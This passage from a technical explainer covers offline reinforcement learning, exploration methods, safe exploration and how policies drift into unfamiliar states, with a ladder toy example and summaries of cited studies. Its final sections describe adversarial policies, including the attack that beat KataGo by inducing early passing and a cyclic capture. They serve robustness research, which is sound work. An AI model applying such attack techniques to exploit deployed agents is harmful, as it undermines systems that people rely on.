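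$$\mathbb{E}_{D}\Big[\big(r + \gamma \hat V(s') - \hat Q(s,a)\big)^2\Big] \quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb{E}_{D}\Big[\big|\tau - \mathbb 1[\hat Q(s,a) < \hat V(s)]\big|\,\big(\hat Q(s,a) - \hat V(s)\big)^2\Big]$$

The first loss averages over randomness in the system. The second pulls $\hat V(s)$ towards the values of the better recorded actions, because when $\tau > 0.5$ it gives more weight to actions with values above $\hat V(s)$ than to actions with values below it.

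Suppose climbing from a rung is worth 1, letting go is worth 0, and 30 per cent of records show a climb. The estimate for the rung is 0.3, the ordinary average, with $\tau = 0.5$, rising to 0.5 with $\tau = 0.7$ and 0.79 with $\tau = 0.9$. As $\tau$ approaches 1, the estimate approaches the highest value among recorded actions, and selection bias returns if that action has few records.

The policy then learns by weighted imitation. *Test-time Offline Reinforcement Learning on Goal-related Experience* (2025) gives the weight of each recorded action as $\exp(\beta(\hat Q(s,a) - \hat V(s)))$. With $\beta$ near zero, the policy copies the recordings, and with a large $\beta$ it favours the best recorded actions. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the main lesson of IQL is that it is possible to improve a policy without maximising over unsupported actions. However, the policy is usually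 a network too, and if it outputs an average action, it may fly a drone straight into an obstacle that the recorded flights passed on the left or on the right.

### Unseen states

These remedies all address unseen actions in recorded states. CQL and IQL average their losses over states in the dataset, so neither objective contains a term for rung 10. BCQ also gives more weight to the lower of two networks' estimates, which reduces values where the networks disagree. But it computes these targets only for recorded next states, so the reduction affects rare states but not states missing from the dataset.

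In *Offline Reinforcement Learning with OOD State Correction and OOD Action Suppression*, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that researchers have paid too little attention to this second problem. When a running policy enters a state outside the dataset, its behaviour there is uncontrolled. Their method, SCAS, trains the policy to return from such states to high-value states in the dataset. In their tests, it also made the policy more robust to disturbances.

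| Method | Unseen action in a recorded state | Unrecorded state |
|---|---|---|
| BCQ | the generator should rarely propose it | the generator and value network extrapolate |
| CQL | training lowers its value | no term in the objective |
| IQL | value training never evaluates it | no term in the objective |
| SCAS | training discourages it | the policy learns to return to recorded states |
| Density penalty in a learned simulator | reward falls as density falls | reward falls as density falls |

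A density penalty can cover unrecorded states if the policy trains in a learned simulator, because simulated runs can leave the recorded region. Tumay, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Guardian-regularized Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning for Smart Weaning of Mechanical Circulatory Devices*, used this approach for pumps that support a failing heart. A doctor gradually lowers the pump level as the patient recovers. Their algorithm, CORMPO, replaces the reward with

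$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\big[\kappa - \log \hat d(s,a)\big]$$

where $\hat d$ is a kernel density estimate and $\kappa$ is a threshold. Pairs with a log density below the threshold lose reward, and pairs above it gain some.

The data came from 379 patients, with records averaging 65.5 hours. A simulator learned from these records, which the paper calls a digital twin, predicted how a patient would respond to each pump level. Tumay and colleagues evaluated every policy in 1,000 simulated six-hour runs, with these average results:

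| Policy | Physiological reward (higher is better) | Abrupt changes (lower is better) | Weaning score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' recorded choices | 0.557 | 1.79 | 0.053 |
| Imitation of the doctors | 0.175 | 0.068 | 0.345 |
| Learned simulator, no penalty | 0.420 | 0.459 | 0.147 |
| Learned simulator, uncertainty penalty | 0.373 | 0.984 | 0.042 |
| Penalty on unsupported values | 0.530 | 0.599 | 0.166 |
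| CORMPO | 0.687 | 0.018 | 0.173 |

CORMPO's physiological reward varied by 0.106 between training runs and the next-best learned policy's varied by 0.152, so the difference between them is uncertain. CORMPO's training reward also included the other two measures, so its good results on those may not come from the density penalty alone.

A separate test on synthetic data supports measuring density instead of prediction uncertainty, which ordinary noise can raise even in familiar regions. When Tumay and colleagues added noise to 80 per cent of the recorded steps, the reward of the policy with the uncertainty penalty fell by 10.6 per cent, while CORMPO's fell by less than 0.1 per cent.

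None of these policies controlled a real patient's pump. The simulator has few records of unstable patients at low pump levels, so its predictions there are extrapolations too. The study therefore can't show whether the penalty would protect patients in that region. CORMPO's performance guarantee assumes that the simulator's error is limited by how far the log density falls below the threshold, and this assumption is hard to check where there are no records.

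### Whether to penalise every unfamiliar action

A penalty on every unfamiliar action, like a count-based penalty, can also rule out good ones. In *Beyond Penalization*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) try to separate helpful unfamiliar actions from harmful ones. Their method, DOSER, trains two diffusion models, which are networks that learn to remove noise from data. One learns the recorded actions for each state, and the other learns the recorded states. An action or state counts as unfamiliar if its model reconstructs it poorly from a noisy copy.

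For each unfamiliar action, a learned model of the system predicts the next state. The action counts as beneficial if that state is familiar and its estimated value is at least as high as that of the state the best recorded action would lead to. Otherwise it counts as detrimental. The value network minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_D\big[(\hat Q - y)^2\big] + \beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb 1_{-}(\hat Q - Q_{\min})^2\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb 1_{+}\big(\hat Q - \eta(\hat Q(s,a^*) + \delta_V)\big)^2\big]$$

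Here $y$ is the bootstrapped target, and $\mathbb 1_-$ and $\mathbb 1_+$ mark detrimental and beneficial actions. Training moves the predicted values of detrimental actions towards the lowest possible value, $Q_{\min}$, and those of beneficial actions towards the value of the best recorded action $a^*$ plus the predicted gain in next-state value $\delta_V$, scaled by a constant $\eta$.

Suppose the ladder had an untried action that jumped up two rungs. A jump from rung 2 would lead to rung 4, which is in the data, so DOSER could count it as beneficial. Climbing from rung 7 would count as detrimental because rung 8 is unfamiliar, whatever the prize there. DOSER could judge the jump correctly only if its model predicted where the jump lands, and the data contain no jumps to learn from.

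On nine standard datasets for simulated robots, DOSER averaged 93.2 on a scale where an expert policy scores about 100. Published averages for CQL and IQL were 77.6 and 83.3, and the best earlier method in the comparison, A2PR, averaged 93.0. Wang and colleagues also tested a version that used the same detector but penalised every unfamiliar action, and it averaged 91.6. Penalising only the detrimental ones raised the average to 92.1, and adding a bonus for beneficial ones raised it to 93.2.

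Separating the actions therefore added 1.6 points on average, much less than the 14 points by which the uniform-penalty version beat CQL. The largest gain, from 58.8 to 63.0, was on varied data from a running robot. On several other datasets, the gain was smaller than the variation between training runs. Wang and colleagues found that narrow datasets needed a stronger penalty than varied ones.

The rule also compares only the next states and ignores the reward of the step itself, so an unfamiliar action that damaged the robot on its way to a good state could still count as beneficial. In a simulator, a wrong label results in a failed run, so a selective penalty is worth trying. For a heart pump, a gain of this size doesn't justify trusting predictions about untried actions unless doctors have separate evidence that an action is safe.

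### When networks generalise correctly

Networks sometimes predict values well for unseen state-action pairs, and varied data make this more likely. In the Atari experiments, the passive learner came closer to the active learner's performance when the active learner took more random actions. Sticky controls, which sometimes repeated the previous action regardless of the learner's choice, had no substantial effect. They made the game less predictable but added no new actions to the recorded data.

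Training on varied states also helps a network learn which features matter. *Explore-Go* gives an example where the background colour happens to match the correct action in every state on the best route. A network trained only on that route can learn to choose actions by colour, and it will then fail when the colour changes. If it also trains on other reachable states, it sees that the same action is correct against several backgrounds, so it is more likely to ignore colour. This can help even in states whose background could not have appeared in any training run.

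A network can score well on its usual route without having learned the right features. Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a deep Q-network on Amidar, a game where the player earns points by filling line segments on a grid. They then started the game with one segment already filled, a state that could not occur in training. The change didn't put the player any further from completing the level, but the network's reward fell by a factor of about ten. The paper also cites a 2017 study by Kansky and colleagues in which policies extrapolated well under similar conditions, given a suitable representation of the game.

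With a simulator, engineers can check generalisation directly. Witty and colleagues suggest starting the policy after a few random actions, from a position a human player reached, or partway through another agent's run. The error in each starting state is then the difference between the network's value estimate and the average return measured from that state.

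## How trying other actions extends the region reached

A recording policy that takes different actions moves the boundaries between the three regions. Suppose a new recording policy on the ladder climbs with probability 0.5 instead of 0.3. In 10,000 runs, the expected number of visits to rung 7 rises from 2 to 78, and the highest rung with at least one expected visit moves from 7 to 13. With the provisional cut-off of 100 visits, the frequently visited region ends at rung 6 instead of rung 3.

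Rung 15 is still hard to reach because it takes 15 climbs in a row, which happens on average once in about 33,000 ($2^{15}$) runs. Each further rung doubles that number, so ten times as many runs reach only about three rungs higher.

Now suppose the climber starts each attempt from the highest rung reached so far and takes one random action there. The climber gains a rung in half of the attempts, so it reaches rung 15 after about 30 attempts. The actions are as random as before, but the climber no longer loses its earlier progress when an attempt fails.

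### Independent and correlated action noise

The simplest exploration method, ε-greedy, picks a random action with probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimated value. If a learner on the ladder currently assigns the higher value to letting go at each rung and ε is 0.1, it climbs with probability 0.05 at each rung. On average, it reaches rung 3 about once in 10,000 runs. Even with ε at 1, it climbs only half the time and needs the 33,000 runs.

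Dabney, Ostrovski and Barreto (2020), in *Temporally-Extended ε-Greedy Exploration*, point out that ε-greedy gives every sequence of actions some chance of occurring, though the chance may be tiny. On an open grid where the greedy policy walked straight down, the learner almost never left a narrow band around that path, even with ε as high as 0.5. They address this by repeating each random action for a random number of steps.

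A learner on the ladder could choose each action at random and repeat it for $n$ steps with probability proportional to $1/n^2$. Each run would then have about a 5 per cent chance of reaching rung 15, so the learner would need about 19 runs on average. The ladder suits this method because the same action is right on every rung. If the correct action alternated between two buttons from one rung to the next, the same method would need about 35 million runs. *State-Novelty Guided Action Persistence in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that a fixed distribution of repeats was ineffective in complex tasks, especially those involving contact with objects. Its method sets the number of repeats according to how novel the state is.

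For continuous actions such as motor commands, the usual method is to add random noise to each action. If every action pushes an object by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1, the object is typically about 10 units from its start after 100 independent pushes. If successive pushes have a correlation of 0.9, the distance is about 41 units. *Action Noise in Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that where the effects of actions add up, independent noise tends to cancel out.

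Researchers describe the correlation by colour. White noise has none, red noise has a lot, and pink noise is in between. According to *A Temporally Correlated Latent Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Eberhard and colleagues found in 2023 that pink noise can be the best choice for learners that reuse old data. *Colored Noise in PPO* (2023) recommends a colour halfway between white and pink for PPO, an algorithm that learns only from its current policy's data. In *Fade to... Red?*, López and Cruz (2026) compared 49 schedules between white and red noise on four simulated tasks with a robot arm or hand. Learning with red noise was as efficient as with pink and produced almost half the jerk, which matters because jerky movements wear out real robots.

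Wider coverage can also harm learning. In a 600-step multi-robot task, *Latent Telepathy* (2026) limited correlated noise to sideways movement in the first 40 steps, when the robots had to choose a route. With this limit, coverage was 0.22 and the success rate was 0.51. When the noise lasted for the whole episode, the success rate fell to 0.10.

The same study shows that a policy may not keep going to a region it has reached. With stronger noise in the first 40 steps, success through an alternative corridor stayed between 0.19 and 0.26 until training iteration 28. By iteration 80 it had fallen to between 0.00 and 0.06, although the noise was still much stronger than the policy's own. The paper's explanation is that the other 560 steps together had more effect on training than the first 40.

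### Novelty bonuses

A novelty bonus gives the learner a reason to plan a route to unfamiliar states. The count-based version adds

$$\frac{\beta}{\sqrt{N(s,a)+1}}$$

to the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$, where $\beta$ sets the size of the bonus. This is much like the count-based penalty with its sign reversed. For images and other large state spaces, the bonus can use a pseudo-count or the error from random network distillation (RND) instead.

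With the ladder's original data, letting go on rung 0 earns a bonus of about $0.01\beta$. Climbing to rung 8 earns about $2.3\beta$ in total, including $\beta$ for the untried climb on rung 7. If every prize has the same probability, the learner therefore goes straight to rung 8. Bootstrapping carries the bonuses back to rung 0 just as it does ordinary rewards.

A learner may collect bonuses for differences that do not matter. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) tested this in a maze with 121 grid cells. When one room also displayed a random number that the learner could not influence, the count of distinct cells rose to 371. A learner with a random network distillation (RND) bonus visited 91 per cent of them, while one trained to reach a goal visited 36 per cent. The RND learner also spent two to four times as long in the noisy room. Its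 higher coverage came from revisiting that room while different numbers were displayed.

Bonuses also don't help everywhere. Dabney and colleagues cite a comparison on Atari games in which several bonus methods performed much worse than ε-greedy outside the games hardest to explore. *CIG* (2026) found that most methods quickly covered the space in a robot task with few possible configurations, and that RND did so before the paper's own, more elaborate bonus.

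### Returning before exploring

In *First return, then explore*, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020) identify two reasons why earlier methods fail to extend the region reached. One is *detachment*, in which the learner loses track of places it could usefully explore from. An exploration bonus can cause this because it shrinks with each visit, so the learner may stop taking the route to a promising place before it has explored beyond that place.

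*Derailment* occurs when exploratory actions stop the learner from returning to a place it has already reached. On the ladder, a climber with a 10 per cent chance of accidentally letting go at each rung gets back to rung 14 in only 23 per cent of runs.

Their method, Go-Explore, works as follows:

1. Keep an archive of visited states, grouped into cells. For each cell, store the best trajectory that led there.
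2. Choose a cell, with a preference for promising ones.
3. Return to it without exploring on the way, either by restoring a saved simulator state or by running a policy trained to reach it.
4. Explore from there with random actions or a policy.
5. Add any new cells to the archive, and replace a stored trajectory if the new one has a higher score or is shorter.

The climber who needs about 30 attempts takes one random action per attempt. Without a simulator to restore, the climber has to repeat the earlier climbs each time, but still needs only about 240 actions in total, compared with about 65,000 for the random policy.

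In the Atari experiments, Go-Explore took 100 random actions after each return, with a 95 per cent chance of repeating the previous action at each step. Its stored trajectories work only if the game responds identically each time, so a second phase trained a policy to imitate them under random disturbances. The resulting policies averaged 43,791 points on Montezuma's Revenge, compared with 11,618 for the best earlier method. They averaged 6,954 on Pitfall, where earlier methods had scored nothing under the same test conditions.

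Ecoffet and colleagues also tested a simulated robot arm that earned a reward only for placing an object on the target shelf. Go-Explore found successful trajectories for all four shelves. An agent trained with a count-based bonus on the same cells found no reward after a billion frames, 50 times as many as Go-Explore used in its exploration phase. It discovered only a fraction of the cells because it earned bonuses for touching the object but never learned to grasp it reliably. This is good evidence for the value of returning to states already reached, because both methods used the same description of the states.

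Go-Explore depends heavily on how engineers define the cells. If a single cell contained rungs 7 to 15, Go-Explore would not record a climb from rung 7 to rung 8 as new. A real robot cannot be restored to a saved state, so Ecoffet and colleagues tested a version that returned to cells by running a policy. This version, with cells based on hand-chosen features, averaged 97,728 points on Montezuma's Revenge. Exploring with the policy found over four times as many cells as taking random actions.

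### Spreading out the occupancy

Another approach is to look for a single policy that spreads its visits widely. One measure of spread is the entropy of the occupancy, $-\sum_s d^\pi(s)\log d^\pi(s)$, which is highest when the policy spends equal time in every state. Pratticò, Novelli and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Pretraining for Reinforcement Learning via Occupancy Coverage Maximization*, instead minimise

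$$\sum_s d^\pi(s)^2$$

The effective number of states a policy visits can be calculated as the inverse of the probability that two states drawn independently from its occupancy are the same. Calculated from shares of time on the ladder, this number is 1.9 for the original recording policy, 3 for a policy that climbs half the time, and 16 for one that always climbs.

In large state spaces, two sampled states are almost never identical, so the ROVER method minimises their average similarity instead of how often they match exactly. It learns a measure of similarity and a model of how states change, and uses the model to calculate the occupancy of candidate policies.

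The model's predictions are close to zero for state-action pairs unlike any in the data. The objective would wrongly score this as unusually well-spread occupancy, so the policy would favour those pairs. ROVER therefore sends such predictions to an imaginary state that the policy can't leave and penalises time spent there. In a severe test where the model learned only from the latest batch of data, the policy without this state kept abandoning and rediscovering the first few rooms. With the state, the policy expanded into new rooms while still visiting the old ones.

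Pratticò and colleagues compared ROVER with several other methods, including RND and methods that reward high entropy or distinguishable behaviours, on small grids of rooms joined by narrow corridors. Several methods visited many states over the course of training, but their policies at any one time mostly stayed in one area. ROVER's final policy still visited all the rooms, and rerunning it covered the grid with about a tenth of the samples needed to explore from scratch.

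The number of steps needed to train ROVER grew roughly in proportion to the number of states, from 2,800 for 43 states to 10,800 for 153. The researchers designed their own grids to expose this kind of failure, and they don't claim the method works at scale.

### What offline learners made of the data

A policy that covers the state space well may not produce the best training data. Pratticò and colleagues therefore collected a fixed dataset with each method and trained two offline learners on it: CQL, which penalises actions that are rare in the data, and DDPG, which has no such penalty. The table shows average scores over seven training runs on a grid of five rooms. Each step subtracts 1 point, and $-300$ means that the policy never reached the goal.

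| Data collected by | CQL, goal in room 2 | CQL, room 4 | CQL, room 5 | DDPG, room 4 | DDPG, room 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | −300 | −300 | −300 | −300 | −300 |
| RND | −11 | −300 | −300 | −300 | −300 |
| APT (approximate entropy) | −11 | −300 | −300 | −300 | −300 |
| SMM (matching a target distribution) | −300 | −300 | −300 | −300 | −300 |
| CIC (distinguishable behaviours) | −11 | −21 | −300 | −101 | −143 |
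| ROVER | −11 | −21 | −26 | −141 | −222 |

CIC and ROVER reached similar parts of the grid, but CIC visited them more evenly, while ROVER's visits were concentrated near the start and along the corridors. Pratticò and colleagues suggest that CQL benefits from frequently recorded chains of steps from the start to the goal, even if visits to the goal itself are rare. They also suggest that DDPG needs more even data because its estimates become unstable where records are few.

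The evidence for CQL is fairly clear, since it reached the goal in room 5 only with ROVER's data, and did so in every run. The evidence for DDPG is weak. If a successful run to room 5 takes 26 steps, the averages correspond to four successes in seven runs with CIC's data and two in seven with ROVER's, and a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

### Exploring before the reward is known

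A policy that visits all states equally often can still leave actions untried. The always-climbing policy spends equal time on all 16 rungs, but it never lets go on rungs 0 to 14, so it collects no data on the prizes there. Ridel and Cohen (2026), in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration*, consider a policy that maximises $\sum_{s,a,h}\log \mu_h(s,a)$, where $\mu_h(s,a)$ is the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$ at step $h$. The logarithm heavily penalises state-action pairs that the policy almost never tries.

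On the ladder, the best such policy climbs from rung $k$ with probability $(29-2k)/(30-2k)$, which falls from 29/30 on rung 0 to 1/2 on rung 14. It tries each of the 30 state-action pairs in at least 3.3 per cent of runs and reaches rung 15 in 14 per cent of runs. About 3,000 runs would therefore record each pair at least 100 times on average. Calculating this policy requires knowing how the system behaves, so their algorithm approaches it by learning as it explores.

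The aim of *reward-free exploration* is to collect enough data to find a near-optimal policy for any reward function that someone chooses later. Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, limit the task to states that some policy can reach with a reasonable probability. They call a state $\delta$-significant at step $h$ if

$$\max_\pi \Pr\nolimits_\pi(s_h = s) \ge \delta$$

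For each state and step, their algorithm sets a temporary reward of 1 for being in that state at that step and 0 otherwise, and learns policies that earn it. It then collects data by picking among these policies at random, with random actions at the target state. It uses these data to estimate the transition probabilities, which a planner can combine with any reward function. In a system with $S$ states, $A$ actions and $H$ steps per run, no policy takes an action in a significant state more than $2SAH$ times as often as this random mix of policies does. This bounds the concentrability coefficient in significant states for every target policy.

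The algorithm can ignore the remaining states because they hardly affect the average return. With rewards between 0 and 1 per step, a visit to such a state can change the return from the rest of the run by at most $H$. There are at most $SH$ combinations of state and step, each reached with probability below $\delta$, so the total effect is less than $SH^2\delta$. Choosing $\delta = \varepsilon/(2SH^2)$ keeps this below $\varepsilon/2$, half the permitted error.

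With 16 states, 16 steps and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this threshold is about one in 82,000. The ladder's original policy reaches rung 15 once in 70 million runs, but the rung is still significant because a policy that always climbs reaches it every time. If each climb instead had a 0.6 probability of failing and ending the run, even the best policy would reach rung 15 only about once in 930,000 runs, and the algorithm could ignore it.

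This reasoning is sound for an average return with bounded rewards, but it does not guarantee safety. A state that occurs once in a million runs barely changes the average, but if it destroys the drone, someone may need to know about it.

Preparing for every possible reward also takes many runs. Ridel and Cohen proved that, when transition probabilities can change from step to step, any reward-free algorithm needs at least on the order of $S^2AH^3/\varepsilon^2$ runs in the worst case. Earlier algorithms come within logarithmic factors of this limit. For a system of the ladder's size and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the limit is about 210 million runs, ignoring constant factors. With a single reward function, it is 13 million, smaller by a factor of $S$. The ladder is much easier than these worst cases.

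### The first value of a newly reached state

An algorithm has to give a new state some value before it has enough records for a reliable estimate. R-MAX assigns the highest possible value until the state-action pair has enough visits. Once Ridel and Cohen's planner has the reward, it instead subtracts a penalty that is larger for pairs with fewer records. A neural network extrapolates a prediction for the new state from other states, and the first record adjusts it.

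With a table of values, the first estimate depends on the initial entry and the learning rate. Suppose all entries start at zero, each update moves an estimate 10 per cent of the way to its target, and the first run to reach rung 8 lets go there and wins a prize, the first won on any rung. The estimate for letting go on rung 8 becomes 0.1. The next run that climbs from rung 7 raises the estimate for that climb to 0.01, and each further run extends the effect one rung lower. If no other run wins a prize, rung 0's estimate first changes after eight more runs to rung 8, and by only a billionth. Replaying the stored steps in reverse order carries the effect all the way down in a single pass.

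If the algorithm averages returns instead, its first estimate of a state's value is 0 or 1. Hoeffding's inequality gives a single return a 95 per cent half-width of 1.36, wider than the whole range of possible returns. A new state may therefore look worthless after one unlucky run, and a learner that always takes the best-looking action may never return to it.

### When some states are dangerous

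A learner that explores at random may have to crash to learn that a state is dangerous. García and Fernández (2012), in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, try to avoid this by classifying states in two ways. An *error state* ends the run with damage or injury, while a *non-error* end state ends it normally. A state is *known* if it lies within a distance $\theta$ of a stored example, and *unknown* otherwise.

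One method starts with a safe but suboptimal policy, such as an existing helicopter controller, and stores examples of its behaviour. It then adds small amounts of random noise to the actions to look for improvements. If the noise takes the system into an unknown state, the original policy takes over and steers it back. The system stays safe but learns nothing new without noise, and as the noise increases it finds more alternatives but damage becomes more likely.

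The method assumes that every error state is unknown and that the original policy can recover from the unknown states it enters. An unknown state may be safe, but the stored examples cannot show this. With a large $\theta$, the method can also classify states on the far side of a wall as known, a weakness it shares with kernel density estimates.

For exploration to be safe, the learner must also be able to return from the new state. On the ladder, no action leads down. If letting go from rung 8 or higher could injure the climber, a rule that allowed only actions with a safe way back would forbid the climb from rung 7. Rungs 8 to 15 would stay unvisited however many runs the climber made. With a "climb down" action, the climber could visit rung 8 if there was already evidence that climbing down from there would work.

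### Expanding a proven safe region

In *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017) prove that their safe region is a *region of attraction*, meaning that the current policy, started anywhere in the region, stays inside it and eventually reaches a goal state. The algorithm starts with a small region and enlarges it by collecting data inside it.

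Data from inside the region can help predict what happens outside it only if the system behaves similarly in nearby states. The algorithm represents this similarity with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a prediction and an uncertainty for each state-action pair. The uncertainty is small near recorded pairs and grows with distance from them. The algorithm also needs a Lyapunov function $v$, an energy-like function of the state that is zero at the goal and positive elsewhere. If every step from the states with $v(x) \le c$ lowers $v$, the set of those states is a region of attraction.

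From the Gaussian process, the algorithm calculates an upper limit $u_n(x,a)$ and a lower limit $l_n(x,a)$ for the value of $v$ after taking action $a$ in state $x$. It then repeats these steps:

1. Adjust the policy to improve performance while keeping the worst-case next value of $v$ low.
2. Find the largest $c$ for which every grid point $x$ with $v(x) \le c$ satisfies $u_n(x,\pi(x)) < v(x) - L\tau$. The margin $L\tau$ covers the states between grid points. It depends on the grid spacing $\tau$ and on a limit $L$ on how fast the relevant quantities can change.
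3. List the state-action pairs inside this region whose worst-case next state is also inside it, meaning that $u_n(x,a) \le c$.
4. Choose the listed pair with the widest gap between $u_n$ and $l_n$, use the current policy to drive the system towards that state, and try the action.
5. Add the result to the Gaussian process and start again.

Suppose the current region contains the states with $v \le 2$, and the model predicts that an untried action will lead to a state with $v$ between 0.9 and 2.1. The action might leave the region, so the algorithm doesn't try it. Once measurements of similar actions narrow the range to between 1.2 and 1.8, the algorithm can try the action. The same measurements might show that the policy would lower $v$ from every state with $v \le 2.3$. The region then grows to include states that the system has never visited.

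Berkenkamp and colleagues proved that, with a chosen high probability, the estimated region always lies within the true one and no measurement takes the system outside it. They also proved that an idealised version of their method eventually explores at least as much as a comparison method that knows the outcomes inside the safe region to within a small error.

The proofs assume that the system has no randomness apart from measurement noise, that its behaviour changes smoothly, and that the limits on how fast it changes are known. They also assume that the initial policy is safe in some small region and that the model's uncertainty ranges contain the true values everywhere with high probability. The exploration proof also assumes that the controller observes the full state, that the measurement noise is well behaved, and that the system can reach any state within the region. Data from inside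 the region cannot by themselves confirm that the model's uncertainty ranges are correct outside it.

A practical version of the algorithm was tested on a simulated inverted pendulum, a rod that a motor has to hold upright. The motor is too weak to bring the rod back up once it leans past a certain angle. The algorithm started with a model that assumed too low a mass and no friction, and its initial policy was safe only in a small region. After 50 measurements, the estimated safe region was much larger and still lay within the true one. The policy, a small neural network, also performed much better, and the pendulum never fell during learning.

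This practical version has weaker guarantees than the idealised one. It drops the exploration guarantee, and in the experiment the researchers narrowed the model's uncertainty ranges so that they held with high probability for each state separately rather than for all states at once. Checking every grid point is feasible for the pendulum's two coordinates, angle and speed of rotation, but not for the drone's twelve. The result therefore shows that the method can work on a small simulated system whose true safe region the researchers could calculate for comparison.

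Some states stay unvisited however long the algorithm runs. These include the angles from which the motor can't recover and safe states that the algorithm cannot prove safe. A poorly chosen Lyapunov function can exclude such safe states, because the region has to follow the function's contours. Safe states also stay unvisited if every route to them crosses dangerous ones. Because the algorithm avoids falls, its data contain none, and the learned model has to extrapolate to predict how a falling pendulum moves.

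## How a running policy leaves the visited region and how this is detected

A policy can enter unfamiliar states even when nobody wants it to explore. Its own small mistakes, a change in the system, a faulty sensor or an opponent can take it there. The policy outputs an action in every state, so an engineer watching only its actions may not notice that it has left the region its data cover.

### Small errors that compound

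Suppose a policy has a 1 per cent chance of leaving the visited region at each step and cannot return. The chance that it leaves within 100 steps is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or 63 per cent. For a drone that makes fifty decisions per second, 100 steps take two seconds. To keep the chance below 1 per cent over a one-minute flight, the chance per step must be below about one in 300,000.

The cost of such errors can grow with the square of the run's length. Consider a policy that imitates an expert and takes a wrong action with probability at most $\varepsilon$ in any state the expert visits. If it makes its first mistake at step $t$ of a run of $T$ steps, it may spend the rest of the run in states the expert never showed it. Suppose it can lose up to 1 at each of those $T-t+1$ steps, compared with the expert. Its expected loss is then at most

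$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon\,(T-t+1) = \frac{\varepsilon\,T(T+1)}{2}$$

Ross and Bagnell proved a quadratic bound of this kind in 2010. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the bound is 0.055 for a run of 10 steps and 5.05 for a run of 100. If the policy could always recover within five steps, each mistake would add at most 5 to the total loss, and the bound for 100 steps would be 0.5. This explains the appeal of methods such as SCAS, which train the policy to return to recorded states.

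On the ladder, a policy cannot return to the visited region once it has left. If a policy should let go on rung 7 but climbs by mistake on 1 per cent of its visits there, each of those mistakes takes it into the unvisited region.

### Changed starts, changed dynamics and faulty sensors

A policy can also begin a run in an unfamiliar state. In *Reliability Quantification of Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Control*, Yoshioka and Hashimoto (2023) trained a controller to push a point mass to a goal at the centre of a square. The square extended 400 units from the goal in each direction, and training runs started 200 to 300 units from the goal. In later tests, the controller reached the goal from starting points throughout the square but failed from those outside it, although the laws of motion were the same there.

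A change in dynamics is harder to notice because the states may still look familiar. A drone carrying a heavy new camera can hover at the same height and tilt as before, but the same thrust now gives it less upward acceleration. The visit counts for those states are still high, but the recorded transitions no longer match what the actions do.

A sensor fault makes the state the policy receives differ from the true state. A tilt sensor stuck at zero gives ordinary readings while the drone tips over. A brief electrical spike makes an ordinary state look strange.

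Small changes to the input can cause a failure. Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained thousands of controllers on a grid game and a robot navigation task, and used formal verification to map the inputs that led to unsafe actions. These inputs sometimes clustered in small regions that ordinary tests would probably miss. For example, 10,000 uniformly random tests have a 37 per cent chance of missing a region that fills 0.01 per cent of the input space. The unsafe regions also moved unpredictably during training, so tests of an earlier version are weak evidence about a later one.

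### Opponents who search for weak spots

A random fault hits a small unsafe region only by chance, but an opponent can search for such a region. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) demonstrated this in two-player games between simulated robots. The attacker could only move its own robot, not alter the victim's sensors. The researchers froze victims that had trained for at least 680 million steps, then used reinforcement learning to train an attacker against each one for 20 million steps.

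In one game, a humanoid robot tries to run past another that blocks its way. As the blocker, the attacker won 86 per cent of games, compared with 47 per cent for a normal opponent. It never stood up but lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner responded with poor actions. When the runner's reading of its opponent's position was fixed at a typical value, the runner won 99 per cent of games against the attacker. This shows that the attack worked through the runner's observations, not through physical contact.

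Gleave and colleagues also checked whether these observations were unfamiliar by fitting a density model to the activity inside the victim's network during games with a normal opponent. Activity during games with the attacker was much less likely under this model. Further training against the attacker protected the victim from it, but repeating the search produced a new attacker that won by physically getting in the way.

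### The attack on KataGo

The robots in those games were clumsier than people, so their weaknesses might have come from a general lack of skill. Go is a better test because the strongest programs play far better than any human. Two players take turns placing stones on a board, and a player captures a group of the opponent's stones by surrounding it. KataGo, a leading open-source program, learned by playing against itself. One part of its network proposes moves, another estimates the chance of winning, and a tree search examines possible continuations before each move.

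Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained attackers as follows:

1. The attacker started with random weights and played against a frozen copy of KataGo. It learned only from its own moves, so that it would not simply imitate KataGo.
2. When the attacker searched ahead, KataGo's own network supplied the replies. The attacker could query this network but had no access to its weights.
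3. Training began with an early, weak version of KataGo. Each time the attacker won often enough, it moved on to a stronger version or to one that searched more.

The first attacker led KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. When KataGo played without search, this attacker won 99.9 per cent of games. After the researchers added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing early, the attacker lost all 1,000 test games.

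They repeated the training against KataGo with the new rule, and the second attacker found a different strategy, the *cyclic attack*. The attacker builds a small group of stones, KataGo surrounds the group with a ring, and the attacker then surrounds the ring. KataGo has many chances to save its stones but doesn't use them, and the attacker captures the whole ring. The table shows results against KataGo without the passing rule.

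| Positions KataGo searched per move | Games | Won by the cyclic attacker |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

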